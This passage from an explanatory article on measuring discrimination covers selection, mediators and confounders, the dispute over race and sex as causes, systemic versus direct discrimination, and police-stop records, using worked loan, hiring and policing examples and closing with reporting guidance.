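- **Baseline:** the gap that would exist if nobody received the treatment.
- **Prevalence:** the difference in how many people receive it, times its average effect in B.
- **Effect:** the difference in its average effect, times the share of A that receives it.
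- **Selection:** the difference in how strongly the treatment goes to the people who gain most from it, measured by the covariance between receiving it and its effect.

Suppose that half of A and half of B go to college. In each group, a degree would add $20,000 a year to the earnings of half the people and nothing to the earnings of the rest. In A, the people who go are those who would gain, while in B attendance is random. College then adds $10,000 to A's average earnings and $5,000 to B's. The groups have the same rate of attendance and the same average benefit, so the selection part accounts for the whole $5,000 difference.

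Selection complicates equalising a factor. Jackson and VanderWeele's intervention gives members of the disadvantaged group random draws from the other group's distribution. If B's students were also the people who gain most from college, these random draws would cost B $5,000 a person on average, even though the two groups already attend at the same rate. When selection is the problem, better information about which courses pay off might help more than a higher rate of attendance.

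Yu and Elwert's causal interpretation requires that people with and without the treatment be comparable after adjustment for the covariates. Where this isn't credible, they suggest doing a sensitivity analysis or interpreting the same numbers only descriptively.

### Mediators and common causes

The explained part combines the contributions of covariates that group membership affects and covariates that are only associated with it. If discrimination by employers leaves B's members with more debt, debt is a *mediator*. If B's members live mostly in the south for historical reasons, and lenders approve fewer loans there, region contributes to the gap without being an effect of belonging to B. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) uses a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which others, to split a gap into a direct effect of group membership, an indirect effect through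 mediators, and a *spurious* effect, which comes from the association between group membership and confounders such as region.

Suppose that 20% of A's applicants and 60% of B's live in the south. In the north, 20% of A's applicants have high debt. Living in the south raises that share by 25 points in both groups, and belonging to B raises it by 10. The lender approves 90% of A's low-debt applicants in the north. It approves applicants less often by 10 points if they live in the south, by 20 if they have high debt, and by 5 if they belong to B. The gap can then be taken apart one step at a time:

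| Approval rates | Mix of regions | Debts within each region | Average approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | A's | 83% |
| A's | B's | A's | 77% |
| A's | B's | B's | 75% |
| B's | B's | B's | 70% |

The spurious effect is 6 points, the indirect effect 2 and the direct effect 5. Standardising over B's mix lowers the rate from 83% to 75% in one step, which gives an explained part of 8 points and an unexplained part of 5. A detailed decomposition would attribute 4 of the 8 points to region and 4 to debt. Only 2 of debt's 4 points come from the effect of group membership on debt. The other 2 arise because B's applicants live in the south, where debts are heavier.

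The split depends on the diagram, which the data can't fully check. Plecko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but in a city with a history of redlining, race partly determined where people could live. If the same is true of the regions here, region is a mediator too, and all 8 points are an indirect effect. Their method also assumes that no unrecorded factor confounds these relationships.

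The same framework can separate the part of a gap that was present in the outcomes a model learned from and the part that its cut-off adds. Suppose an employer has hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants, and a model learns these rates exactly. If the employer then hires everyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50%, it will hire every man and no women. The original gap was 2 percentage points, and the cut-off adds 98. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore argue that anyone who justifies using a factor should specify whether the justification covers only the differences present in the outcome or also those that the cut-off adds.

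### The dispute over race and sex as causes

We can call the 5 points a direct effect of group membership only if it makes sense to ask how the lender would have treated the same applicants as members of A. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "No causation without manipulation", and nobody can assign a person a different race.

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, offer a way to avoid this problem. If a regression adjusts for socioeconomic status early in life, they interpret the coefficient for race as the inequality that would remain if the racial groups had the same distribution of early socioeconomic status. In Jackson and VanderWeele's wage data, that is the 0.30 left after the first intervention. This interpretation requires imagining a change to family circumstances, not to a person's race. Their *Rejoinder*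 (2014) to commentators adds that the coefficient's meaning depends on whether the analyst adjusts for circumstances early or later in life.

VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger interpretation, as the joint effect of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. This requires treating them all as changeable in principle and measuring everything that confounds their effects.

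Others define the effect of race as the effect of how a decision-maker perceives race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) describes this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. A researcher can't change an applicant's race but can change the name on a CV, as in paired audits.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), the philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the model behind all such comparisons. Their main objection is to *modularity*, the assumption that one can change a single relationship in a causal diagram and leave the others as they were, rather than to the difficulty of manipulating race and sex. They use Catholicism as an example. Going to Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what makes someone Catholic, not causes or effects of being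 Catholic. An individual Catholic can reject the Pope's authority, but it's unclear what effect Catholicism would have if we removed everything that makes it Catholicism.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the rates within departments were roughly equal. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments with more applicants per place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats choice of department as a mediator and uses the direct effect of sex on admission to measure intentional discrimination. They reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social category, so adjusting for department doesn't isolate the effect of sex.

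Their objection is to inferring "no effect of sex" from "no gap within departments". It does not affect the descriptive result that departments admitted men and women at similar rates, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to investigate admissions committees or the number of places in each department. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, goes further and rejects the model of discrimination as the effect of changing the race of an otherwise identical person.

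Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, accepts that race may include associated traits but denies that this rules out causal analysis. In Leavitt's main example, adapted from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, a prosecutor reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. One can compare a Black and a White suspect who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, or a Black suspect arrested there and a White suspect arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side. Both comparisons are well defined because membership of these racial categories depends on actual or presumed descent, so a White suspect arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still White.

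Leavitt calls the first kind of comparison the *all-else-equal effect*. The second, which lets the other traits vary with race as they do in society, is the *all-else-within-race effect*. A single experiment with randomised files can estimate both. If the experiment found the same approval rates as in the loan example, the all-else-equal effect would be 7 to 9 points, depending on the reference mix. The all-else-within-race effect would be the full 23 points, because each group would keep its own debts.

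The choice of which effect to estimate can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the all-else-within-race effect was positive.

This is a good answer to the claim that causal analysis must hold everything else equal, but it doesn't settle which effect counts as discrimination. A lender that gave every applicant's debt the same weight would still have a large all-else-within-race effect if B owed more, and people will disagree about whether to blame the lender. Leavitt acknowledges that choosing an effect means taking a position on what a racial category is. In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, the economist Evan Rose argues that researchers also need to measure the "first stage",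 meaning how much the people they compare differ in perceived racial identity. A paired audit can find a small gap simply because its names are weak signals of race.

### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

In *Systemic Discrimination: Theory and Measurement* (2022), the economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas divide *total discrimination*, the whole gap in treatment between equally qualified people from different groups, into two parts. *Direct discrimination* occurs when a decision-maker treats people from different groups differently even though their other observed characteristics are the same. *Systemic discrimination* arises when equally qualified people from different groups differ in the characteristics the decision-maker observes, for instance because of past discrimination.

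Suppose that all the applicants for a job would do it equally well. Their previous supervisors recommended 80% of A's applicants but only 40% of B's. The new employer hires 90% of the applicants with a recommendation and 50% of those without one, whichever group they belong to:

A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%

B: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66%.

After adjustment for recommendations, the unexplained part is zero, so the employer doesn't discriminate directly. Total discrimination is still 16 points, all of it systemic. If the employer instead hired only 80% and 45% of B's applicants in the two recommendation groups, total discrimination would be 23 points. Weighted by A's mix of recommendations, 9 of these points would be direct and 14 systemic. The arithmetic is the same as in the original loan example, but the explained part measures systemic discrimination here only because all applicants are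 equally qualified. In the loan example, B's heavier debts might also reflect a lower ability to repay.

An unexplained part can also be positive when the audited system treats everyone alike. Suppose the lender considers both debt and income, and approves applicants from A and B at the same rate for every combination of the two. With the incomes from the earlier example, it approves 90% of A's low-debt applicants and 85% of B's, because fewer of B's have high incomes. It approves 50% of high-debt applicants in both groups. An auditor without income data would find an unexplained part of 4 points over A's mix. Those points may reflect discrimination that lowered B's incomes, but not unequal treatment by this lender.

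To measure total discrimination, the analyst needs a measure of qualification that earlier discrimination hasn't distorted. Arnold and colleagues' bail study came close to having one by comparing defendants with equal misconduct potential.

An adjusted gap of nearly zero can indicate that a disparity arose at an earlier stage, as in a study of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Reviewers gave each proposal a preliminary score, and panels then discussed roughly the best half. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) uses data from 2014 to 2016, when panels discussed 56% of the proposals from white applicants and 44% of those from Black applicants. It estimates that equalising the preliminary scores would cut the gap from 12.3 percentage points to 0.1 (95% interval −2.7 to 2.9), and that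 equalising career stage, degree and the institution's funding would make little difference.

Each panel discusses a limited share of proposals, so a better score for one can push out another. The calculation allows for this, but it assumes that no unrecorded aspect of a proposal's quality affects both its score and the panel's decision. If that assumption holds, the panels' choice of proposals adds little to the disparity already present in the scores. But the scores are themselves judgements by reviewers who saw the applicants' names and institutions, so the result can't show that the review process as a whole is free of discrimination. Prakash and colleagues sensibly conclude that people trying to reduce the gap should look for the causes of the difference in scores.

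### When the records begin after an earlier decision

Police records usually contain only people officers stopped, and personnel files only people the employer hired. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo argued in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020) that this selection can hide discrimination. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the Black and White people in the records are not comparable.

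Suppose officers see the same number of serious and minor incidents involving each group. They stop everyone in the serious incidents, but in the minor ones they stop 10% of the White people and 50% of the Black people:

| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Minor incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops in serious incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Stops in minor incidents | 100 | 500 |
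| Uses of force in serious stops | 20 | 24 |
| Uses of force in minor stops | 2 | 20 |
| Uses of force per stop | 11% | 7% |
| Uses of force per incident | 2% | 4% |

Officers use force against Black people twice as often per incident, but in the stop records they appear to treat Black people more gently. This is because officers make many extra stops of Black people for minor incidents, in which force is rare, and these stops lower the average rate of force per stop.

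If the records include how serious each incident was, adjustment can correct part of this. It shows that officers used force more often against Black people than against White people, by 4 percentage points in serious stops and 2 in minor ones. But it still leaves out the harm from the extra stops. Officers used force against Black people 22 more times than against White people. If they had stopped both groups equally often, the difference would have been 6. The other 16 cases occurred in stops that would not have happened if officers had treated Black people like White people.

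Knox and colleagues propose calculating a range for the total effect, based on assumptions about the share of stops of minority civilians that would not have happened if those civilians had been White. Data from an outside source, such as traffic cameras or a survey of police encounters, could help narrow the range.

Johann Gaebler and colleagues defend narrower studies in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2022). They consider prosecutors, who decide whether to charge people the police have arrested. Biased arrests don't prevent an analyst from measuring discrimination in the charging decision. The analyst needs a weaker condition, *subset ignorability*, which requires that arrested people of different races with the same recorded characteristics be alike in whatever else would affect the prosecutor's decision.

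The two sides are partly measuring different things. Knox and colleagues want to measure the effect of race on the whole encounter, including the stop, while Gaebler and colleagues want to measure its effect on one later decision. The weaker condition is most believable when the decision-maker works from a file that the analyst can also see. It is more believable for a prosecutor than for an officer on the street, and more believable still for a lending algorithm, because the auditor can obtain every input.

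Selection can also create a gap when the later decision is fair. If an employer hires applicants from group B only when they are exceptional, and then promotes everyone by ability, B's employees will be promoted at a higher rate. An audit that can't measure ability would make the employer appear to favour B.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge an adjusted gap only if the report gives enough detail to tell which claim it supports:

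- The outcome, both groups' averages, the crude gap, and how the records identify each person's group.
- Who is in the data, and which earlier decisions they had to pass through to get there.
- Every covariate, with the reason for adjusting for it, who recorded it and when. A score that the decision-maker assigned needs more explanation than an applicant's age.
- The results with and without any covariate whose legitimacy is in dispute.
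- The reference mix, the result over the other group's mix, and the number of people without counterparts.
- The method, with a standard error for each part of the gap, and the likely effect of omitted factors.
- For a claim about an intervention, what would change, for whom and by what means, and which confounders the analyst measured.
- For a claim about discrimination, who is supposed to have discriminated, at what stage, and what makes two people equally qualified.

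The analyst should also publish the code and, where privacy allows, the number of people and the average outcome in each cell. For the loan example, a short summary might read:

> The lender approved 82% of 1,000 completed applications from group A and 59% of 1,000 from group B. Among applicants with the same recorded debt, it approved those from group A more often, by an average of 9 percentage points when weighted by group A's mix of debts (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 7 points when weighted by group B's (2 to 12). The comparison adjusts for debt because the lender uses it to judge whether applicants can repay. Differences in income could account for some or all of the remaining gap, but the lender supplied no income data. The files also leave out people who enquired about a loan but never applied. These figures describe the lender's decisions and do not show why group B's applicants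 owe more or how the gap would change if their debts fell.
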